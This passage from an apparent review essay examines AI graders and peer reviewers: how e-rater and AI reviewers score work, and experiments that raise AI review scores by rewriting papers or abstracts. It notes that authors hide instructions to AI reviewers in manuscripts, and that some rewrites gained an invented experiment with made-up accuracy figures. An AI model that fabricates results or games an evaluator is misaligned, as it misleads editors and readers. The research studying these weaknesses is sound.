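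The preference for complex English has shrunk but may not have disappeared. The most complex versions scored a third of a point higher than the simplest. Some of that gap could come from differences in content, since the simplest versions were about seven words shorter on average.

The stock sentence, in which the student promises to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", added 0.17 points on average, whatever the question. Walsh and Ivan call the effect very small and note that the sentence does contain some relevant information. But they tried only one such sentence, which takes a few seconds to memorize, and a student could learn several.

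In the third experiment, answers to the wrong question on the same skill still averaged 2.38, well above the minimum of 1, and the scorer gave the minimum to only 13% of them. The sample included weak answers as well as strong ones, so a polished, memorized answer about collaboration would probably score above that average on a collaboration question it did not fit. This might be worth trying for a student who would otherwise score 1.5.

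Both researchers work for the company that runs the low-stakes test, and they examined only one system. Much of its success probably comes from using models to check for particular behaviors rather than to judge the writing overall. A general chatbot with a rubric may behave differently, since some of the models Soumik tested favored padded answers. A writing test also has to count vocabulary and sentence structure, since these are part of what it measures. Language models have largely stopped repetition and irrelevant padding from raising scores, at least in a careful system, but memorized sentences still raise them a little.

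### Essays that AI wrote

A feature-based scorer rewards correct grammar, varied vocabulary and clear organization, and a chatbot can provide all of these on any topic. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, studied essays by popular language models and found limitations in how e-rater scores text that AI wrote or heavily influenced. They recommend new features that capture deeper thinking. The older features were useful because fluent prose took skill, and skilled writers tended to have something to say. Students can now get fluent prose from a chatbot, so fluency is no longer evidence that they have that skill or something to say.

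It is less clear how scorers based on language models treat such essays. The Korean study in which AI essays outscored student essays does not settle the question, but the résumé experiments give a reason to expect these scorers to prefer AI prose. To test this for essays, researchers would need to have experienced teachers and the model grade the same student and AI essays, with authorship hidden, and check whether the model's scores favor the AI essays by more than the teachers' scores do.

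Students cannot use a chatbot in a supervised exam, but they can memorize text that one wrote beforehand. Samant and colleagues found that some of the essays their detector missed contained template language that was not on its list. A chatbot could write a new template for every student, and none would be on any list until several people had used it.

### Writing teachers against test makers

The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) came out against machine scoring in 2013. Its *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* argues that computers cannot judge logic, accuracy, humor or the quality of evidence, and that machine scoring pushes teachers to spend their time on what matters least. It also warns that the scores will separate students by whether they know how to trick the machine. NCTE's deeper objection would apply even if nobody could trick the scorer. People write to reach other people,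 and a student whose only reader is a machine may conclude that the writing isn't worth anyone's time. NCTE would rather have teams of teachers assess portfolios of each student's work over time.

Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a study of e-rater's classroom version in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in scores. TIME reported that Perelman got the highest possible score for an essay that blamed high tuition fees on teaching assistants with private jets.

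Measurement researchers answer that machines agree with human raters. Shermis (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses*, describes a 2012 public competition that used about 22,000 school essays on eight topics. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect. Depending on the topic, agreement between two human raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, and agreement between machine and human scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. Klein (2008), in *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,359 students at 14 colleges, and also found that machine scoring did not widen the gaps between racial groups or between men and women. The results on groups differ between tests, though. On the GRE's argument task, ETS found that African American test-takers averaged 3.1 from e-rater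 and 3.3 from human raters.

Agreement between machine and human scores is weaker evidence when the human scores are poor. NCTE suspects that machines match human raters only because testing companies train the raters to score like machines, for instance by telling them not to judge whether a claim is true. ETS's work on the generic version of e-rater fits this suspicion. Its researchers found that topic vocabulary did so little to predict the human raters' scores that content could not have been very important to them either. That conclusion may be too strong, since counting topic words is a crude way to measure content. But if it is even partly right, e-rater gives content little weight because the human raters whose scores it learned from did the same.

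A better argument for machine scoring comes from an ETS study of 5,950 students who took the GRE writing test twice. The study compared how well different kinds of scores from one occasion predicted the human score from the other. One human rater per essay came within half a point 72.9% of the time, two came within half a point 76.6% of the time, and one human plus e-rater did so 77.7% of the time. The two tests had different topics, so the result shows more than an ability to imitate a rater on a single essay. It suggests that e-rater measures something lasting about the writer, which could be skill but could also be fast typing or a memorized template that the student reuses.

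Defenders of machine scoring also point out that human raters have the same weaknesses. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* analyzed a large set of scores from highly trained raters and found that longer texts scored higher even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency. Formulaic writing is also older than machine scoring. Perelman quotes a 1983 report on placement tests at Brooklyn College, where people read the essays. A whole batch of papers repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Perelman cites this to show that human readers notice coaching when a machine would not, but it also shows that students had learned to write by formula for human readers, presumably because they expected it to work.

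Each side is right about a different use of the technology. E-rater made human scores more reliable and gave students little to exploit when it was a second reader that could only call in another person, but as the only reader it rewarded copied paragraphs and fluent nonsense. Perelman does not object to computers that help students revise, and Shermis reports that the 2012 competition led researchers to recommend that machines score essays alone only on low-stakes tests. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to pay a human to read every essay. Opponents of machine scoring won in Australia, where education ministers indefinitely postponed a government plan to have machines score the writing in national school tests by 2020.

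### Has classroom writing changed?

Perelman predicts that if machines score important tests, teachers will have students memorize word lists and pad their prose. There is good evidence that something like this happens in test preparation, where coaches sell templates and change them when the scoring changes. For ordinary schools, there are stories such as the one from Utah, but very little direct evidence that machine scoring has changed how students write in class. The research Perelman cites on teaching to the test is mostly about the effects of testing in general, and the five-paragraph essay was common in classrooms long before most states considered machine scoring.

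Because states switched to machine scoring at different times, researchers could test the teachers' prediction. They could collect ordinary class assignments, which no machine grades, from before and after a state switched, and compare them with assignments from states that kept human raters. If essays became longer, more formulaic or more alike only where the scoring changed, that would strongly support the prediction. Texas redesigned its test to require far more writing at the same time as it switched, so researchers could not tell from Texan essays alone whether the machine or the new test had caused a change.

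## AI reviewers of scientific papers and the authors who write for them

Unlike a student in an exam room, who has to memorize anything that might please the scorer, a scientist can revise a paper for months with a chatbot's help before submitting it. Other researchers then review the paper, describing its strengths and weaknesses and usually giving it a score. An editor or conference committee member uses the reviews to decide whether to publish it. Submissions have grown much faster than the supply of reviewers, and AI now writes some of the reviews, with or without the organizers' approval.

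### Official and unofficial AI reviews

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote a labeled review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. A language model examined every paper in five passes, covering problem framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

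The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations to accept or reject, and they did not replace any human reviewers. Authors still had reason to want a favorable AI review, because senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers advanced to the second round.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their biggest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Some people worried that authors would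 write for the AI's preferences rather than for scientific quality. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer, so strong feelings about AI could have affected the results in either direction.

At ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, reviewers themselves used AI, which ICLR's policy allowed if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR publishes its reviews, and *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports an analysis of all of them by Pangram, an AI-detection company. According to a finer breakdown that Li and colleagues cite, people wrote only 43% of the reviews without AI. AI wrote 21% in full and edited the rest, mostly lightly.

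Detectors make mistakes, so Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked Pangram's labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of using AI. Pangram had labeled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-written, which suggests that it finds most AI reviews, although some authors may have looked at Pangram's public results before they complained. They also cite a test in which Pangram flagged almost none of the reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. The 21% figure is therefore probably about right.

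Forbidding AI doesn't fully prevent its use. At ICML 2026, a third large AI conference, some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. Baumann and colleagues report that the organizers used watermarked copies of the papers to catch violations, found that about 1% of all reviews broke the agreement, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

AI reviewers are now common enough for authors to take into account. Baumann and colleagues analyzed the final decisions on 14,174 ICLR papers. Of these papers, 8,108 (57%) had at least one review that Pangram classified as fully AI-written. These reviews included scores, unlike AAAI's official AI reviews.

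### What AI reviewers comment on

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared about 9,000 human reviews from ICLR 2026 with about 9,000 AI reviews of the same papers. The AI scores averaged 4.43 and the human scores 4.13. The abstract describes the gap as a full point, but the results show a gap of 0.3.

The two groups also commented on different things. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than AI reviewers to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviewers were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems). A language model sorted the comments into these categories, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them.

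Some adaptation to AI reviewers would help science. An author who expects a complaint about reproducibility may describe the method in more detail. But the same author may spend less time making the paper clear if fewer reviewers seem to reward clarity.

### How alike the reviews are

A second review is most useful when it raises something the first one missed. To compare reviews, Baumann and colleagues used a program that converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. The similarity of two reviews is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

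similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers and compared the models' reviews with the human ones. They also took all 75,800 real ICLR reviews and compared the AI-written ones with the rest, some of which people had written with AI help. Identical texts get a similarity score of 1, and texts with nothing in common score close to 0.

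| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Different papers, real ICLR reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

Reviews of the same paper are bound to resemble each other, especially in their summaries. When Baumann and colleagues left out the summaries and strengths, the human reviews became much less alike, while the AI reviews remained about as similar as before. The models also reused questions across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

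The difference was much smaller among real ICLR reviews, at 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.14 when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length. In their experiment, every AI review followed the same instructions, whereas ICLR's reviewers presumably wrote their own instructions and used a variety of models. The experiment therefore exaggerates how alike AI reviews are when reviewers choose their own tools. If a conference ran one official system for every paper, its reviews would be more like those in the experiment.

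Another weakness of embeddings is that two reviews can use similar language to make different criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the criticisms themselves. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews, so one AI reviewer can add a lot to a human panel, but a second would add less because it would repeat some of the first one's criticisms.

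Agreement between AI reviewers also helps an author who wants a higher score, because a paper written to score well with one will probably score well with another. In Baumann and colleagues' small sample, the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers.

### Whether the scores predict acceptance

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores 0.710.

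People wrote most of the reviews, so a paper's human average usually combines more scores than its AI average and contains less random error. This probably explains much of the gap. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores.

The test also can't show which scores were closer to the paper's merit. The decision-makers had read the reviews and may have given less weight to those that looked AI-written. In that case, human scores would predict the decision better even if they were no more accurate.

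### Rewriting a whole paper for a higher score

Baumann and colleagues then tried to raise papers' AI scores without any new research. They gave a language model the text of a paper and an AI review of it, and told the model to revise the paper for a higher score. Nobody checked the revised paper before an AI reviewed it again. They call this "paper laundering", and it cost about $0.25 per paper.

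They tested all 24 combinations of four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the same 60 papers. On average, rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. More scores rose than fell with every reviewing model. Scores from GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's, and because both rewriting models were also GPT models, self-preference may be part of the reason.

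A paper at a conference like ICLR gets about four reviews. A rise of 0.45 in the scores AI reviewers give would raise the paper's average by about 0.11 if AI wrote one of those reviews, and by the full 0.45 if AI wrote all four.

The rewriting changed tone more than anything else Baumann and colleagues counted. The models added 78% more hedging words, such as "may", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust". The extra hedging is a little surprising, since other experiments suggest that AI evaluators penalize uncertainty. The models may have added it in response to complaints that a paper claimed too much.

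Baumann and colleagues also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an experiment that nobody had run, with invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a theorem without a proof. An author who submitted the invented experiment would commit fraud, and a reviewer who rewarded it would make a worse mistake than overrating style. Five papers are too few to show how often such additions occur.

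Rewriting also made the papers more alike. By the same cosine measure, the average similarity of their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, an increase of 6.5%. Baumann and colleagues report comparing 6,903 pairs of papers, but 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs, so it is unclear what they counted. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the reviewers' preferences. Two closely related models did all the rewriting, and their default style might have made the papers more alike even if they had only corrected the grammar.

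### Changing only the abstract

A model that rewrites a whole paper can change almost anything in it, but Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers they used.

Their 100 papers included 40 that ICLR had rejected in 2025 and 40 AI-generated papers rejected by Agents4Science, an experimental conference where AI acts as both author and reviewer. The journal Nature Communications had accepted the other 20. A model reworded each abstract without changing its meaning, wrote a new one from a summary of the paper, or presented the contribution as more important than it was. A program tried different versions and kept the one an AI reviewer scored highest.

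Li and colleagues had the AI reviewer score each paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with the new one. They counted an attempt as a success if the average score rose and a statistical test gave less than a 5% probability of so clear a rise by chance. At least one of the three approaches succeeded for about 38% of the 80 rejected papers. Because each paper had three chances, up to about 14% might have passed by luck, well below the observed 38%.

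Among the successful attempts, scores rose by an average of 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini as the reviewer and 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash. An author who tried this could expect a smaller gain, because these averages leave out the failed attempts.

Scores rose for more than half of the papers that the AI had first rated below 4, compared with fewer than 30% of those it had rated between 4 and 7. Low scores have more room to rise, but this is still a problem for any journal that wants to use AI to screen out weak submissions, because authors can most easily change the scores of those papers.

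The method worked less well on the journal papers. Rewriting the abstract succeeded for four of the 20 papers with Gemini and one with GPT. This test would produce one success in 20 by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that length made the difference, because the journal papers were about twice as long and the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text.

Authors rarely know which model a reviewer will use or what instructions it will get, so Li and colleagues tested the rewritten abstracts on other models and with other review instructions. Fewer succeeded, but those that did still produced large gains. The AI's repeated scores for a paper also tended to agree more closely after a rewrite, unless the rewrite exaggerated the contribution. An editor who ran several AI reviews as a precaution could therefore become more confident in an inflated score.

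### Papers about failures and risks

A paper's topic can also affect the score AI gives it. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference where AI reviewed papers by people and by AI, then revised the ones it had rejected. Many of the human papers that it kept rejecting were about the limitations of AI models. They analyzed how models go wrong, checked them for bias, or showed how to get around their safeguards.

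Li, Gu and colleagues tested whether these papers were simply weaker by pairing each limitation paper with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from ICLR's human reviewers. If AI reviewers weighed the two kinds of paper as people do, the average gap in their scores would be zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the limitation papers 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. For two of the three models, the penalty was about as large as the average gain from having AI rewrite a whole paper.

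After five rounds of revision, GPT-5.5's average score for the persistently rejected limitation papers had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75, and Gemini's had barely changed. Yet human reviewers had given these papers average scores of 4.5 to 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

The comparison treats human scores as the standard, and human reviewers may be too generous to papers about limitations. It also covers only AI research. But all three models' scores differed from the human scores in the same direction, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. Li, Gu and colleagues suspect the cause is training models to give positive responses.

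Tone may matter as well as topic. Among the human-written papers, AI scores fell as the number of negative words in the abstract rose. Among the AI-written papers, scores rose with the number of negative words, but these papers stayed positive in tone however many they contained. An author could respond by describing a serious flaw more cheerfully, or by dropping the subject and proposing a new method. Comparing drafts would not reveal the second choice, because the critical paper would never have been written.

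In the same simulation, all three models scored AI-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics, even though the experiments in the AI papers were never run. To save money, the researchers had the AI predict the results instead and limited how impressive they could be. People with graduate training in computer science, who weren't told which papers were AI-written, then compared the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most favored the AI paper. They preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3% of the time, and otherwise called it a tie. Because these were the most extreme pairs, they don't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree overall.

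### The case for AI reviewers

The strongest evidence in favor of AI reviews comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which sets a high standard for the AI to beat. Its human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on papers before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The collection contains 124 papers and 134 reviews from 2019 to 2026, and covers statistical, mathematical and purely qualitative research.

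Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice. The first time it got the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. The second time it got instructions designed for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs.

The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion, though King and Worthington had expected a mixed result. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

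Earlier experiments with products and résumés suggest that an AI judge might prefer AI prose. To address this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company and tested for the bias by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the papers.

In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the computational biologist Heng Li objects to using one AI to judge another, citing Baumann and colleagues' evidence that AI models think alike. Li is not convinced by the human editors' judgments either, because the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, and so could not judge the scientific depth of a review.

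Li's first objection is weaker against the finding on incorrect claims than against the overall rankings, since whether a claim is true doesn't depend on taste. Rewriting a human review in the AI's style removes a difference in prose, but two models may still rate the same criticisms as important. AAAI's respondents complained about how the AI reviews weighed criticisms, saying they gave too much attention to minor issues.

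Li also argues that nobody has tested AI reviews under normal conditions, in which authors must answer every comment. At AAAI, authors did not have to reply to the AI. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper, and thinks a long review that misses the central scientific issue is worse than a short one. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, but admits that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work from them.

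Other comparisons have come out differently. The study of Nature-family papers found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but that their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.2 did at least as well as that best human reviewer on 48.6% of the papers. King and Worthington cite a comparison at BMJ Open in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and one at a cardiology journal in which editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington used a newer model than GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the difference. AI reviews are now clearly useful to authors, and probably better than many human reviews at finding errors.

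### A better review can still come with a gameable score

King and Worthington's results don't contradict the rewriting experiments, because their study compares advice, while the experiments tested scores. The rapidPeer service asks reviewers to help authors revise, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. Baumann and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that low-effort edits could change scores.

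Most authors who used rapidPeer were presumably writing for human readers, so the study shows how AI reviews perform before authors adapt to them. By comparison, E-rater agreed well with human raters on ordinary essays but not on essays written to fool it.

Suppose an AI reviewer gives one paper 5.0 and a better one 5.5, and both scores are right. A human reviewer whose scores are often off by a point would frequently put the two papers in the wrong order, so the AI is the better judge. If the weaker paper's author then writes a new abstract that raises its score by 0.88 points, to 5.88, the AI ranks it first every time.

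Comments are harder to game than scores, but authors can still game them. In one example from Li and colleagues, a reworded abstract with the same meaning led the AI to list more strengths and fewer weaknesses. An editor who read that review would get a better impression of the paper even without a score. But rewording an abstract doesn't fix a mistake in an equation, and when an AI review points out such a mistake, the editor can check the equation.

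How much this matters depends on how far editors rely on the AI. At AAAI, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. People don't always notice what influences them, so the true share could be higher.

### Does rewriting improve the papers?

Defenders of rewriting can argue that a clearer paper deserves a higher score, and readers in an earlier experiment tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers easier to read, but say that the changes in their experiment served the AI reviewer's preferences, and that widespread rewriting would make papers more alike even if each one became clearer.

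The simulation by Li, Gu and colleagues gives some idea of how much was real improvement. They examined 22 papers that AI had revised in response to AI reviews. When AI reviewed the papers again, 230 of the earlier criticisms no longer appeared. Of these, 56 called for something that rewording could not provide, such as a comparison with another method. The revisions had dealt with 81 of the other 174.

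The revisions therefore fixed some real problems. But the other 149 criticisms, almost two-thirds of the total, disappeared without being addressed. Some would have disappeared anyway, because an AI reviewer doesn't raise the same points every time. Others may have disappeared because the revised papers sounded more convincing. The researchers could have separated these two causes by having the AI review the original papers a second time and counting how many criticisms disappeared without any revision.

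Li and colleagues assumed that the new abstracts did not change the papers' merit, and did not ask people to rate the papers. This assumption is safe for the experiments and data, which stayed the same, but less safe for the quality of the writing, since a new abstract might explain the paper better and an exaggerated one might make the writing worse.

Neither rewriting experiment asked experts to score the old and new versions without knowing which was which. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review their own paper and printed the review in an appendix. It lists the missing human ratings as a weakness and gives the paper 8 out of 10. With blind expert ratings, the equation for a single edit would show how much of the 0.45 points was improvement and how much was gaming.

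### What authors are known to do

In all these experiments, researchers had the papers rewritten to test AI reviewers. The experiments show that an author could easily raise a score, but they don't show that authors actually do this.

Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which many conferences now treat as misconduct. These instructions are the clearest evidence that some authors deliberately try to influence AI reviewers. Rewording an abstract to please an AI breaks no rule and looks like ordinary editing, so nobody knows how many authors do it. Some conferences also encourage authors to revise with AI. Li and colleagues note that ICML 2026 introduced a tool that gives authors AI feedback before the deadline.

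Authors can also adapt without meaning to. Many already use an AI writing assistant, as the changing vocabulary of abstracts shows. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average AI score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the 6 that the simulation required for acceptance. The papers' style also moved closer to that of AI-written papers. An author who only wants better English may therefore gain as much as one who is trying to impress an AI reviewer.

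## When adaptation makes people's work more alike

Premise 4 is that adaptation makes people's work more alike. This is visible only when pieces of work are compared with each other. Every essay in a class can become clearer and better supported while the essays grow more alike, and a school that looks only at the scores will notice only the improvement.

### Measuring variety

Average pairwise similarity is a common measure of how alike texts are, and Baumann and colleagues used it to compare peer reviews. Suppose essays A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and essay C has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The average is 0.6. If C's writer revises it so that its similarity to both A and B is 0.7, the average rises to 0.73.

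The measure relies on embeddings, which mix topic, wording and format. A higher average similarity could mean that students now make the same argument, or only that they all begin with a question.

Another approach is to sort the texts by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp( −Σ p × ln p ),

where p is the share of texts that use each idea. If 20 students choose among four arguments and split 8, 6, 4 and 2, the effective number is 3.6. If they split 17, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.8. All four arguments are still there, but the class has slightly less variety than one that divides evenly between two. The result depends on how finely the researcher sorts the ideas.

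In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared college application essays by 372,793 people from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but the ideas within each essay were less varied and the essays were more similar to one another.

### Supply, selection and adaptation

AI can make an institution's accepted work more alike in three ways. Writing assistants can give many people similar text. Evaluators can select similar work from a varied pool. People can also adapt their work to what they think an evaluator rewards.

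Each route needs its own experiment. To isolate supply, a researcher gives an assistant to half the writers and keeps the judge the same for everyone. To isolate selection, the researcher has people and an AI evaluator choose from the same pile of finished work, then compares the variety in the two selections. To isolate adaptation, the researcher gives all the writers the same tools but leads half to expect an AI judge and half to expect a human one.

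Premise 4 is about people adapting their work to AI evaluators, but most studies of homogenization measure only supply, meaning AI's help in producing the work. An essay that a student wrote with a chatbot for a human reader is weak evidence of what the student would have changed for an AI grader.

### A model of writers moving toward one style

Suppose that style varies along one scale, such as formality from 0 to 10, and that an evaluator rewards one point on it, t. Each writer moves a fraction a of the way there:

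new style = (1 − a) × old style + a × t.

If t is 7 and a is 0.3, a writer at 2 moves to 3.5 and a writer at 8 moves to 7.7. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4.2, or 70% of its old size. Variance is based on squared distances, so it falls to (1 − a)², or 49%, of its old value. These percentages are the same for any value of t.

If everyone moved another 30% of the way each year, variance would be 24% of the original after two years and 12% after three, and would eventually vanish. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyzes a richer model of repeated AI use, in which a style is a set of probabilities for features such as word choices and sentence types. Variety also vanishes in this model if all writers move toward the same style. But if writers keep giving some weight to the style they prefer, each settles at a mixture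 of that style and the AI's, and some variety survives. If all writers conform equally, retraining the AI on their text moves the shared norm but doesn't change how far apart they end up.

The simple version assumes that everyone adapts, but if only some writers do, variety can increase for a while. Suppose the average style is 4, the variance is 1, the evaluator rewards a style of 8, and half the writers move 30% of the way there. Those writers become more like each other but less like the rest, and the variance of the whole group rises by about 10%.

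It also assumes that everyone aims at the same point. If writers' guesses about t vary as widely as their original styles did and are unrelated to those styles, the variance falls to 58% of its original value instead of 49%.

The most important omission is any reward for standing out. When 500 people apply for five interviews and nearly all of them open with the same kind of polished summary, an applicant has a reason to write something else, but it helps only if the judge notices the difference. A recruiter who has read 80 similar summaries will probably welcome a different one. An AI evaluator that scores each application separately has no information about which features are rare. One that receives many applications together could reward rarity if instructed to.

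Thejaswi and colleagues include a preference for distinctiveness in part of their analysis and find that writers may still conform more than is best for the group. A writer who conforms benefits from being easy to read, while part of the harm from lost variety falls on other people.

### How alike the models' own answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar AI models' answers are. The researchers had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, using requests like those people send to chatbots. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two applicants who use different companies'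 chatbots may therefore submit similar text.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. But two metaphors about time will always be more similar to each other than to an advertisement for a phone case, even if the metaphors have nothing else in common.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of the sameness is real, however, because pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither team collected answers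 from people, so it is unclear how much more varied human answers would have been.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues report that metaphors about time form two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had an AI model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, mainly because some models answered with a list, and it fell to 1.9 among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor.

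Schaeffer and colleagues are right that "two groups" describes the answers poorly, but a person who asks for one metaphor for time will still usually get a river. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so users have some control over how similar their text becomes.

### What happens when people write with an assistant

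People can edit or ignore what a model suggests, so their work can vary more than the model's answers do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* summarizes the early experiments. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a chatbot-style model made argumentative essays more alike, and Doshi and Hauser found that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to have access to GPT-4o-mini and 45 to write without AI. Of the 55 with access, 28 had the model write less than 40% of the text, if any, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the others on a map of the essays' embeddings, while the light users' essays were as spread out as those written without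 AI. Heavy users were also 69% more likely than the group without AI to take a neutral position, according to a model that classified the essays.

The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to rely on it. Those with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written something neutral even without it.

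A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Three AI models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The students had made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes that mostly went in one direction, even when the instructions asked only for grammar corrections. When given a general request to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which removed much of the first-person writing.

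In the simple model, variance falls because writers who start far from t move further than those who start near it. Movement in a shared direction alone would not reduce variety. If every essay became more formal by the same amount, the differences in formality between them would stay the same.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, measured the change in variance directly. They had GPT-5-mini revise each of 1,375 student essays, about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, in three ways. They asked it to improve the essay, to make a stronger argument with counterarguments, or to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored all the versions on five features, from 1 to 5. The table shows how the variance of the scores changed.

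| Feature | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, changed most consistently. Before revision, the weakest third of essays averaged 2.09 and the strongest third 3.49. After the simple request, they averaged 4.07 and 4.12, narrowing the gap from 1.40 points to 0.05. The effect on depth of argument depended on the prompt. The same model working on the same essays reduced variety with two prompts and increased it with the third.

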